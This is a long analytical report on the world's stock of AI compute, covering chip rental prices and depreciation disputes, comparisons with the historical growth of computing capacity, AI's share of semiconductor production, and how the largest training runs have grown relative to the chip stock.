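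Rents for the A100 have fallen about 18% a year. At that rate, they would take another five to seven years to reach $0.40, when the first A100s would be 11 to 13 years old. Hardware failure or the end of software support might well come sooner.

A shortage of power can make an old chip uneconomical much earlier. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that a data center operator with a fixed power supply has to choose between old and new chips. Running an H100 then costs the operator the income that newer chips could earn with the same electricity.

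The rated power of Nvidia's chips gives a rough estimate of this cost. One kilowatt can run 1.43 H100s, or B200s with the computing power of 2.1 H100s, so switching to B200s adds about 0.68 H100e per kilowatt. If that extra computing power rented for $2.35 an hour per H100e, a recent price for H100s, and the chips were busy 70% of the time, it would bring in about $9,700 a year.

The B200s would cost about $31,000 per kilowatt, so they would take more than three years to pay for themselves, not counting their servers or the resale value of the H100s. Scrapping working H100s to make room is therefore unattractive unless the owner cannot get power anywhere else. Replacing A100s saves more electricity, since B200s have 2.7 times as much computing power per kilowatt.

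### The depreciation dispute

Depreciation spreads a chip's cost over its expected life, so a $36,000 chip expected to last six years reduces reported profit by $6,000 a year. If the chip is expected to last three years, it reduces profit by $12,000 a year, but for half as long. The total is the same, but the longer schedule makes early profits look better, especially at a company that buys more chips every year.

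In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused large technology companies of depreciating their chips over too many years, which he called "one of the most common frauds in the modern era", according to Fortune (2025). He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies generally assume that chips last five or six years, while Burry argued that they would be obsolete in two or three, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*.

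Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, put the expected AI infrastructure spending of eight major companies in 2025 at more than $300 billion. A change in depreciation would not by itself reduce the cash that companies have for buying chips, since they have already paid for the old ones. It could still slow the growth of the stock if lower reported profits made investors less willing to finance new purchases.

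Companies have both lengthened and shortened their depreciation schedules. Amazon raised the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and later to six. In 2025 it cut this to five years for some of its AI hardware because technology was developing faster. The cut supports the direction of Burry's argument, but not a life as short as two or three years.

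Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered the critics at a conference on 18 November 2026, saying that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. The research firm Alpine Macro also called fears about depreciation overstated. Duprey (2026) concluded in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that the rents customers pay for older chips are evidence against Burry's warning.

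Rents had fallen steeply in the two years before Burry made the charge. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract by October 2025. The price of that contract then rose 38% in five months, to $2.35 by March 2026, and CoreWeave reported increases for the A100, H100 and H200. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after the chip's release. Epoch AI found that rents rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and considered growing demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

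Whether a chip pays for itself within three years depends heavily on when its owner bought it. Zeoli follows an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70% of the time. After operating costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in less than a year and a half. At a rental price of $2.35 an hour, it would earn about $12,000 a year from then on.

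A buyer who paid $40,000 and earned $12,000 a year from the start would need more than three years to recover the cost. At the 2025 low of $1.70 an hour, it would take five years. If Burry were right that chips are worthless after three years, such a buyer would lose money, but one who bought in 2023 would still have made a large profit.

Zeoli therefore objects to the timing of the charges, not to the six-year life. The example chip earns about half of its six-year total in the first two years, but the usual schedule charges $6,667 every year. That is 21% of what the chip earns in its first year and 56% of what it earns in its sixth. Zeoli prefers a schedule in which the annual charge falls from $11,400 to $1,900, in line with the chip's falling rent.

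In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) argues that an old chip still working does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment was good. Rajgopal separates several ways to value a chip, including replacement value, the current cost of buying the same computing capability. A chip running at full capacity can be worth much less by this measure than in its owner's accounts.

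An H100 bought at the 2023 average price of about $31,000, for example, would still have had a book value of about $20,700 two years later on a six-year depreciation schedule. By then a customer could buy the same peak computing power for about $15,000, since a B200 cost $37,000 and was 2.5 times as fast. The owner's accounts therefore overstated the cost of replacing the chip by more than a third.

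The evidence so far contradicts the claim that AI chips become worthless in two or three years. But rents have held up during a shortage, so the evidence does not establish that a six-year depreciation schedule is right for the chips companies are buying now. Blockworks reports an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $21 billion of depreciation. That leaves $4 billion to pay for electricity, staff and interest, and even a modest shortening of the schedules could push depreciation above revenue.

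### What slower growth would change

If the stock grew more slowly, old chips would make up more of it and their lifetimes would start to matter. The table assumes growth has been constant for many years. The last two columns show how much of each year's additions would only replace chips retiring that year.

| Growth per year | Share of stock over two years old, if chips last six years | Additions that replace retired chips, six-year life | Additions that replace retired chips, three-year life |
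|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 16% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 2.0× | 24% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 1.5× | 39% | 9% | 30% |
| 1.3× | 49% | 21% | 46% |
| None | 67% | 100% | 100% |

At today's growth rate, whether chips last three years or six makes a difference equal to about 6% of additions. At 1.5× a year, the difference is about 21%. If additions stopped growing, the stock would level off at twice the size with a six-year chip life as with a three-year one.

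How slower growth affects the value of old chips depends on why growth slows. If factories or power companies can't keep up with demand, rents stay high and owners have good reason to keep old chips running, as in 2026. A slowdown in chip design would also support the value of old chips, because new chips would have less of an advantage.

If demand weakens instead, rents fall and the oldest chips become uneconomical first. With operating costs of $0.40 an hour, H100s on contracts at $2.35 an hour could withstand an 83% fall in rents, but A100s would not be worth running after a fall of 61% to 75% from current rents. Owners would then retire many A100s at once, so sales would overstate the growth of the running stock.

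Slower growth would also expose the accounting problem. Zeoli calculates that equal yearly depreciation charges take 29% of the cash a company's chips earn when its fleet grows 75% a year, because most of the chips are new and earn high rents. That share rises to 40% when the fleet stops growing. Reported profit margins would therefore fall by about 11 percentage points even if no chip failed and no company changed its depreciation schedule.

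## Comparison with the historical growth of world computing capacity

The stock of AI compute is growing faster than the world's total computing capacity did in any period for which estimates exist. The total capacity of general-purpose computers, such as PCs and phones, grew 1.6× a year from 1986 to 2007, while that of AI chips has grown 2.3× to 2.6× a year in recent years. The difference is mainly due to much faster growth in spending on AI chips, which have not improved faster per dollar than earlier computers did. Spending can't keep growing at this pace once AI chips make up most of the chip industry's output.

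### Counting the world's computers

The best-known estimate of the world's computing capacity comes from *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011). Hilbert and López multiplied the number of devices of each type by that type's speed in instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory.

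The devices in use at any time were made in different years, so the researchers gave each year's devices their own speed. If 60 million older PCs run at 1 billion instructions a second and 40 million new ones run at 1.5 billion, each group contributes 6 × 10¹⁶ instructions a second. The researchers drew their data from more than 1,100 sources, including sales records, product specifications and collectors' inventories. For countries without data, they used a typical profile for either rich or poorer countries.

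They counted six types of general-purpose computer: PCs, game consoles, mobile phones, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, and pocket calculators. They separately counted application-specific devices, which users can't freely program, including the controllers in cars and household appliances, the signal processors in phones and CD players, and graphics chips.

The table combines figures from the 2011 paper and from Hilbert and López's *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012). Growth is the average yearly factor since the previous row.

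| Year | General-purpose (instructions per second) | Growth per year | All devices counted | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5× | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6× |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8× | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9× |
| 2007 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6× | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.0× |

The world's general-purpose computing capacity grew 61% a year, doubling about every 17 months. The 2011 paper's abstract gives 58% a year and a doubling time of 18 months, but the paper's text shows that these figures are per person. Application-specific capacity grew 86% a year in total and 83% per person, doubling every 13 to 14 months.

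General-purpose capacity grew fastest in the late 1990s, when PCs spread around the world. Hilbert and López put the peak growth rate at 88% in 1998. Growth in total capacity sped up again after 2000 because of graphics chips, which provided 97% of application-specific capacity by 2007.

Graphics chips are the closest historical parallel to AI chips, and many AI chips descend from them. In 1986 graphics chips had at most 10% of application-specific computing capacity, and the total was much smaller than in 2007. Their capacity must have grown at least 2.1× a year over those 21 years. The AI stock's growth is fast by comparison, but not unprecedented for a young type of chip. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for PCs because Hilbert and López consider the application-specific count the least complete part of their work.

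### Later estimates

Nobody appears to have repeated the full count since 2007. Hilbert's website lists later updates for data storage and telecommunications, but none for computing.

Naik (2014), in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed that all the world's computers running at full capacity could do between 10²² and 10²⁴ floating-point operations a second. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, this would mean growth of 1.8× to 3.4× a year since 2007. The notes are unvetted and rely partly on Hilbert and López, so the guess is weak evidence of whether growth had changed.

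Extending the old trend to the present is risky too. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

### The falling cost of computation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers a much longer period but measures the cost of computing instead of world capacity. The study compares 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern PCs, with a person doing arithmetic by hand. It links several speed tests, because a test for an adding machine can't measure everything a modern computer does.

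Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a computation fell about 7-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of that fall came after about 1944, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Nordhaus reports logarithmic declines of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that. This means a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before in the earlier period, and 1.9 times as much in the later one.

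That second figure is hard to reconcile with the growth of world capacity. If each dollar bought 1.9 times as much computing as the year before, while world capacity grew only 1.6 times a year, spending on computing power must have fallen about 15% a year, even though computer sales were growing rapidly. The two studies use different speed tests, which probably explains much of the conflict.

Other studies that Nordhaus cites found that quality-adjusted PC prices fell 35% to 40% a year in the 1990s, also in logarithmic terms. At that rate, a dollar bought 1.4 to 1.5 times as much each year as the year before, and spending would have had to grow only about 10% a year to produce the measured growth in capacity. These studies may understate the improvement in computing itself because they cover whole PCs, whose other parts get cheaper more slowly than their processors.

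### What Moore's law does and does not claim

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted five points for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point showed the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. Larger chips spread some costs over more components but are more likely to contain a defect, so the cost per component is lowest at an intermediate size, which was about 50 components in 1965.

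The number of components on a chip had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, with the number reaching 65,000 by 1975, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. In 1975 he forecast slower growth. Nordhaus gives the new doubling time as 18 months, while Hilbert and López, like most modern accounts, use two years.

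Moore's law does not directly describe how fast a chip is, how many chips factories make or how many remain in use. Doubling every two years means growing 1.4× a year, which is slower than the growth of either world computing capacity or the AI stock. Even doubling every 18 months, which matches the growth of general-purpose capacity per person, means growing only 1.6× a year.

More components usually help designers build faster chips, but component counts and performance don't grow at the same rate. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001, computer performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply.

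### Obstacles to comparison

The table compares the main growth rates. The supercomputer row shows growth in the speed of the world's fastest machine, from the TOP500 ranking as cited by Nordhaus.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers | 1986–2007 | 1.6× | 17 months |
| Application-specific devices | 1986–2007 | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Fastest supercomputer | 1993–2006 | 1.9× | 13 months |
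| Graphics chips | 1986–2007 | at least 2.1× | at most 11 months |
| Nvidia's AI chips in use | since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| World stock of AI compute | latest year | 2.6× | 9 months |

The historical and AI estimates use different units. Hilbert and López used instructions per second because most records from the 1980s and 1990s did, and they converted FLOP/s figures for supercomputers and graphics chips. They acknowledge that the measure favors some processor designs over others. Nordhaus's conversion factors imply that one FLOP on a supercomputer is equivalent to about three instructions, but supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, so this ratio may not hold for AI chips, which mostly use 16 bits or fewer.

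The measured size of the AI stock depends heavily on the numerical precision used. By Nvidia's specifications, 20 million H100s could do 4 × 10²² operations a second with 8-bit numbers but only about 1.3 × 10²¹ with 64-bit numbers. If general-purpose capacity had kept growing 1.6× a year after 2007, it would have reached roughly 3 × 10²² instructions a second by 2025. The capacity of AI chips would then have been between about 4% and 130% of that figure, depending on the precision.

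Converting computing power to another unit by a fixed factor would not change its growth rate, but measuring it at a different numerical precision would. Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and its newer chips are slower than its older ones at 64-bit calculations. Measured at 64-bit precision, the computing power it sold would probably have shrunk instead of nearly tripling. The fast growth of the AI stock therefore describes capacity for AI and does not extend to every kind of computing.

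Personal devices also sit idle most of the time. Hilbert and López estimate that people used only 6% to 9% of general-purpose capacity, based on time spent at their machines. Real use was even lower, because a computer does almost no work while waiting for someone to type. Data centers keep AI chips much busier, so comparing installed capacity understates AI's importance. This has little effect on the comparison of growth rates, since the share in use stayed within that range for two decades.

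The AI stock is also a single class of chip, while the historical totals combine old and new products. From 2000 to 2007, PC capacity grew about 1.5× a year and game console capacity at least 1.7×. A fast-growing new product raises the total only slightly until it makes up a large share of that total. Graphics chips are a fairer comparison for AI chips, and the two differ much less in growth rate.

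### Why the AI stock has grown faster

The specialisation of AI chips may explain little of the growth measured since 2019, because the big jump in speed from matrix circuits came earlier, with Volta in 2017.

Even with specialisation, the computing power per dollar of AI chips has not grown unusually fast. It has risen 30% to 49% a year, depending on the period and the chips compared. For PCs in the 1990s, the rate was 42% to 49% a year by the lower estimates and about 90% or more by Nordhaus's. Specialisation has probably helped AI chips keep improving while progress in other processors slowed, but it does not explain why the stock of AI compute grows faster than the world's computing capacity did in the past.

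The larger difference is in spending. Spending on AI chips has recently grown about 70% a year, compared with perhaps 10% a year for general-purpose computers between 1986 and 2007. Such fast growth was possible because AI started as a small part of both the chip industry and its customers' budgets. The small initial stock also made early percentage growth look high, but that effect soon fades.

AI chip production could also have grown by drawing money and factory capacity away from other products, though in 2025 the money did not come mainly from other chips. WSTS (2026), the chip industry's statistics organisation, reported total chip sales of $796 billion for that year, and its figures imply about $630 billion for 2024. Excluding Epoch AI's estimates of spending on AI chips and their high-bandwidth memory, chip sales still rose about 15%.

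AI chips also took little factory capacity from other products before 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, in both 2024 and 2025. Additions to the stock of AI compute grew 2.7× in 2025 without a larger share of these wafers, partly because total wafer output grew and partly because newer chips got more computing power from each wafer.

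The same companies used over 90% of advanced packaging capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but most of that capacity was new and built for AI. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

Phone and PC makers now compete directly with AI companies for memory, and this competition has become much stronger in 2026. Memory makers are expected to earn almost four times as much as in 2025, mostly because of higher prices. In April, the research firm Gartner predicted that high memory prices would destroy or delay demand for non-AI products into 2028.

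### AI's share of chip production

AI data centers will account for 36.5% of the world's chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53% by 2030, according to an August forecast by Gartner (2026). The share depends on what counts as AI and how it is measured:

| Measure | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Revenue from AI chips, 2026 (Gartner, April) | about 30% |
| Revenue from AI data centers, 2026 (Gartner, August) | 36.5% |
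| Advanced processor wafers, 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 12% |
| TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | about 60% |
| TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, 2027 (SemiAnalysis) | about 86% |

The last two rows come from SemiAnalysis posts collected by PulseAugur. They cover only TSMC's 3-nanometer processes, to which many AI designers are moving, while Epoch AI's figure also includes older 4- and 5-nanometer processes. The increase from 12% to 60% therefore exaggerates how much capacity AI gained in a year.

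Deloitte puts AI's share of chip revenue at roughly half, compared with Gartner's 36.5%, although AI chips make up less than 0.2% of all chips sold. In dollars, the AI forecasts are closer, at about $490 billion for Deloitte and $570 billion for Gartner. Deloitte assumed total chip sales of only $975 billion in 2026, while Gartner's total is $1.6 trillion, and most of that difference is in sales of non-AI chips.

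Revenue is also a poor guide to how many chips factories make. Gartner forecasts that memory will account for more than 80% of the increase in industry revenue in 2026, while revenue from other chips will grow only 22%. Changes in memory prices could therefore raise or lower AI's share of revenue a great deal even if factories produced the same chips.

### What happens as AI's share rises

AI can't keep growing faster than the chip industry forever, because its share can't exceed 100%. Starting from 36.5%, it could grow at most 2.7-fold by displacing every other kind of chip. At 70% growth a year, that would take less than two years. In practice, the industry can also expand, but it has to expand faster as AI's share rises. If sales of all other chips stay flat:

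required growth of the chip industry = AI's share × growth of AI chip revenue

| AI's share at the start of the year | Industry growth needed for AI revenue to grow 70% |
|---|---|
| 25% | 18% |
| 36.5% | 26% |
| 53% | 37% |
| 90% | 63% |

The chip industry's revenue grew 26% in 2025, and Gartner expects 25% growth in 2027. At AI's current share of that revenue, 25% growth is almost enough for AI revenue to grow 70% for another year. It would not be enough once AI's share passed one half, unless sales of other chips fell or the industry grew faster.

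In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its AI revenue would grow 55% to 60% a year through 2030, and in July its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the forecast was getting stronger. AI now brings in about a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). If buyers' spending grew at the January rate and each dollar bought 30% to 49% more computing power every year, additions to computing capacity would grow 2.0× to 2.4× a year, slightly less than the recent 2.5×.

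The advantages of starting small and displacing other products must both run out as AI's share of chip revenue rises. Specialisation has no such fixed limit, although some gains, such as those from smaller number formats, can't continue for long. If AI chips made up nearly all chip revenue, their sales could grow only as fast as the industry. With industry growth of 25% a year and the same gains in compute per dollar, the compute added each year would grow 1.6× to 1.9× a year, about as fast as world computing capacity grew between 1986 and 2007. With industry growth of 10%, it would grow only 1.4× to 1.6× a year.

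## Growth of the largest training runs compared with the stock

The largest AI training runs have grown 4× to 5× a year, about twice as fast as the stock of AI compute. They outpaced the stock because developers used a larger share of the world's chips and trained for longer. Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, used about 1% of the computation that the world's AI chips could have done in 100 days in mid-2025. It is unclear whether runs have kept growing that fast since then. Anthropic says that most of the models it released in 2026 used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

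### Comparing a total with a rate

Training compute is a total and the stock is a rate, so the two are related as distance is to speed. Multiplying the stock by a length of time gives the most work that all the chips could do in that time. A training run gets only some of the chips, and those chips work below their peak speed:

training compute = stock × share × utilisation × duration

The compute used by a training run equals the stock's computing power multiplied by the share of it that works on the run, the fraction of peak speed that those chips achieve (utilisation), and the run's duration in seconds. For example, with a stock of 10²² FLOP/s, a run that uses 1% of the stock for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

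The yearly growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth of training compute = growth of stock × growth of share × growth of utilisation × growth of duration

Training runs grow exactly as fast as the stock if their share of the chips, the efficiency with which they use them and their duration all stay the same. Runs can grow faster than the stock only if at least one of these three factors increases. When runs grow 5× a year and the stock grows 2.3×, the three factors together have to grow about 2.2× a year. When runs grow 4×, the factors have to grow about 1.7×.

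The comparison also has to use the same number format for the run and the stock. Developers have mostly trained with 16-bit numbers, so the calculations below use 16-bit speeds, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an H100.

### How fast the largest runs have grown

Few developers publish a model's training compute, so researchers usually estimate it in one of two ways. They can count the operations, which number about six per parameter for each token of training text: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer has not disclosed the parameter and token counts, researchers can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation.

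Researchers estimate the trend by plotting models by release date and fitting a line to the logarithms of their training compute. The result depends on which models they include. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4× a year since 2010. They counted a model as notable if it was widely cited, widely used, historically important or the best at some task. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates, and has since published a new rate for language models.

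| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Among the ten largest when released | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Among the ten largest when released | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| Leading language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4 to 6 |

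The largest runs grew faster before 2018 than after. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments used only a tiny share of the computing power available, so researchers could raise that share very fast for a few years once they saw that larger models worked better. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters.

The 4.2× figure excludes two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which were far above the trend. Including them lowers the estimated growth after 2018 to 3.3× a year. Most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, so it is debatable whether they belong in the comparison.

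Epoch AI checked its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4× a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of 5× gives 3 × 10²⁵, compared with an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 itself. The test is weak because GPT-4 was also in the data used to calculate the growth rates. Using only models released by June 2020, the rate would have been 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the largest, so a forecaster at the time would have had a much wider range.

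In November 2026 Epoch AI still estimated that the training compute of leading language models was growing 5× a year, and that it had increased about 10,000-fold since 2020. Grok 4 used only about 1,700 times as much training compute as GPT-3, which is equivalent to growth of 4.3× a year. Epoch's trend follows the five largest models at any time, and GPT-3 was probably well above it in 2020, which would make growth measured from GPT-3 slower than the trend.

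### Grok 4's share of the stock

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP comes largely from the company's public statements, which Epoch AI calls often vague. A run of 100 days at 40% utilisation is a reasonable assumption for a model of this size.

The main chip designers had sold about 12.6 million H100e by the end of June 2025 (the 16.5 million of September minus that quarter's sales). Their 16-bit peak speed was about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP/s, so Grok 4's share was:

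5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.25 × 10²² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2%

That is the equivalent of about 146,000 H100s working for 100 days. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Share of the stock |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Utilisation of 20% | 2.3% |
| Run of 50 days | 2.3% |
| Run of 200 days | 0.6% |
| Only chips already running, with a three-month lag (9.6 million H100e) | 1.5% |
| Stock of September 2025 (16.5 million H100e) | 0.9% |
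| All arithmetic in 8-bit numbers | 0.6% |
| Half or twice as much training compute | 0.6% or 2.3% |

Utilisation may be the weakest assumption. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The model spends much of the time writing long answers, which leaves a chip's arithmetic circuits mostly idle. If half the chip time went to ordinary training at 40% utilisation and half to reinforcement learning at 8%, the average would be 24% and Grok 4's share would be 1.9%.

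The size of xAI's Colossus data center limits these assumptions. It had about 200,000 H100s and H200s in early 2025, or 2.1% of the chips then running. On all of those chips, the Grok 4 run would have taken 73 days at 40% utilisation or about 120 days at 24%, both of which are plausible. Grok 4's share was therefore probably between 1% and 2%, unless xAI also used a lot of compute elsewhere.

### How the share has risen since GPT-3

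The same calculation works for earlier models, but only with Nvidia's chips, because nobody has a count of Google's TPUs for 2020. For every model, the table below counts only the Nvidia chips in use, so Grok 4's share is higher than in the calculation above. The table assumes 40% utilisation for every run. The last column shows how long all of those chips together would have taken to do the run, which does not depend on how long the run actually lasted.

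| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Nvidia chips in use (FLOP/s) | Share over 100 days | Time for the whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1% | 2.5 hours |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.6% | 14 hours |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 2.2% | 52 hours |

The speeds for 2020 and 2023 come from Epoch AI's series for Nvidia, and the 2025 speed adds later sales with a three-month lag. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,700-fold, while the stock of Nvidia compute grew about 80-fold. The remaining factor of 21, or 1.8× a year, must come from the share of the stock used for each run, its utilisation and the length of the run. This additional growth was spread fairly evenly over the five years.

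Longer runs explain a large part of the rise in the largest runs' share of the stock. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the largest runs have become about 1.4× as long each year. At that rate, if Grok 4 took 100 days, a typical large run in mid-2020 would have taken about 18. GPT-3 would then have used 0.6% of Nvidia's stock during those 18 days, not 0.1%, and the share would have risen about fourfold by 2025 instead of 21-fold.

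The 1.4× figure for yearly growth in run length may be too low. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute grew 4.8× a year and attributes about a third of that growth to longer runs. On a logarithmic scale, a third of 4.8× is about 1.7×, while 1.4× is only about a fifth. The two figures may come from different sets of models. If runs did lengthen 1.7× a year, that explains nearly all of the gap between the growth of the largest runs and the growth of the stock, and the share of the world's chips used in those runs hardly rose.

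Utilisation probably contributed little to the growth of training compute. Epoch AI left it out of its breakdown of that growth because the trend was small and few models had data. It attributed about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models, and 48% among the five largest, to the use of more chips. Developers can also raise a run's share of the stock by connecting several sites, as Epoch AI reports Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

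### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Epoch AI warns that it knows little about the training compute of closed models after early 2025, and it still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Epoch AI's growth rate of 5× a year therefore mostly describes older models, even though it updated the page in November 2026.

The best new evidence is in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that many of the models took far less and that people often overestimate the compute needed to train Anthropic's models, according to a Chinese report on the disclosure, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,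 2026) reports a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is small by the standards of 2025. About 29,000 H100s, or 0.15% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of that year, could complete it in 100 days at 40% utilisation. All 20 million would take three and a half hours, while Grok 4's training run would have taken 28 hours on the stock of mid-2025.

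The statement is consistent with much larger runs, because it covers only "most" models and a developer releases many small ones. Anthropic's latest family includes Haiku and Sonnet, which are smaller and cheaper than its best models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. He considers about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP possible for Fable 5, which would still be less than Grok 4's training compute.

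Nesov's revised guess also shows that public estimates can be too high. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, roughly the work of 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to about 25,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. An H100 does half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so the new total is about a quarter of the old one. An outsider who correctly guesses the number of chips can still get the training compute wrong by a factor of two by assuming the wrong number format.

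Anthropic has an interest in how people read these numbers. AI safety laws in California and New York set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10²⁵. Evidence that strong models fall below the current threshold supports that argument. But Kaplan and McCandlish know the true figures, and colleagues could easily expose a false statement, so their disclosure is much better evidence than an outside estimate.

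### Are the largest runs still growing as fast?

If the largest run had kept growing 4× to 5× a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. No developer has announced a run near that size.

The hardware for such a run exists. If SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 reached its projected 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, it could do 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which runs Anthropic's work, already had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, enough for 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have occupied it for about six days, so Anthropic kept most of its runs small by choice.

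In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks to spend more effort on security and safety research, according to 机器之心. Nesov expects that run to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the model comes out in mid-2027, its training compute would be three times that of Grok 4 two years earlier. That is growth of 1.7× a year, slower than the growth of the stock. This calculation is only an illustration because it relies on a guess and a single company's schedule.

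OpenAI has published one indirect clue to the growth of its training runs, its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Much larger runs would produce such a fall, but so would better training methods or data, and the published curve doesn't show how much each contributed.

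The largest runs have probably grown more slowly than 5× a year since mid-2025. No run larger than Grok 4's has become public in 17 months, and one leading developer has advanced the state of the art with runs a fraction of that size. The evidence is thin because OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have not disclosed comparable totals. A single unannounced run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would put the record back on its old trend. Such a run would have used about 3.4% of the 43 million H100e sold by September 2026 for 100 days at 40% utilisation.

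Measuring training runs in FLOP may also understate growth in their use of chips. If developers spend more of their chip time on reinforcement learning, average utilisation falls, so a run can occupy a larger share of the world's chips without a matching rise in FLOP. In the example with 24% utilisation, Grok 4 needed two-thirds more chip time than it would have at 40%.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

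Final training runs now use a small part of a leading developer's compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3× a year. At $2.35 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $165 million. Ten such runs a year would account for about 4% of Anthropic's annual spending at its third-quarter rate.

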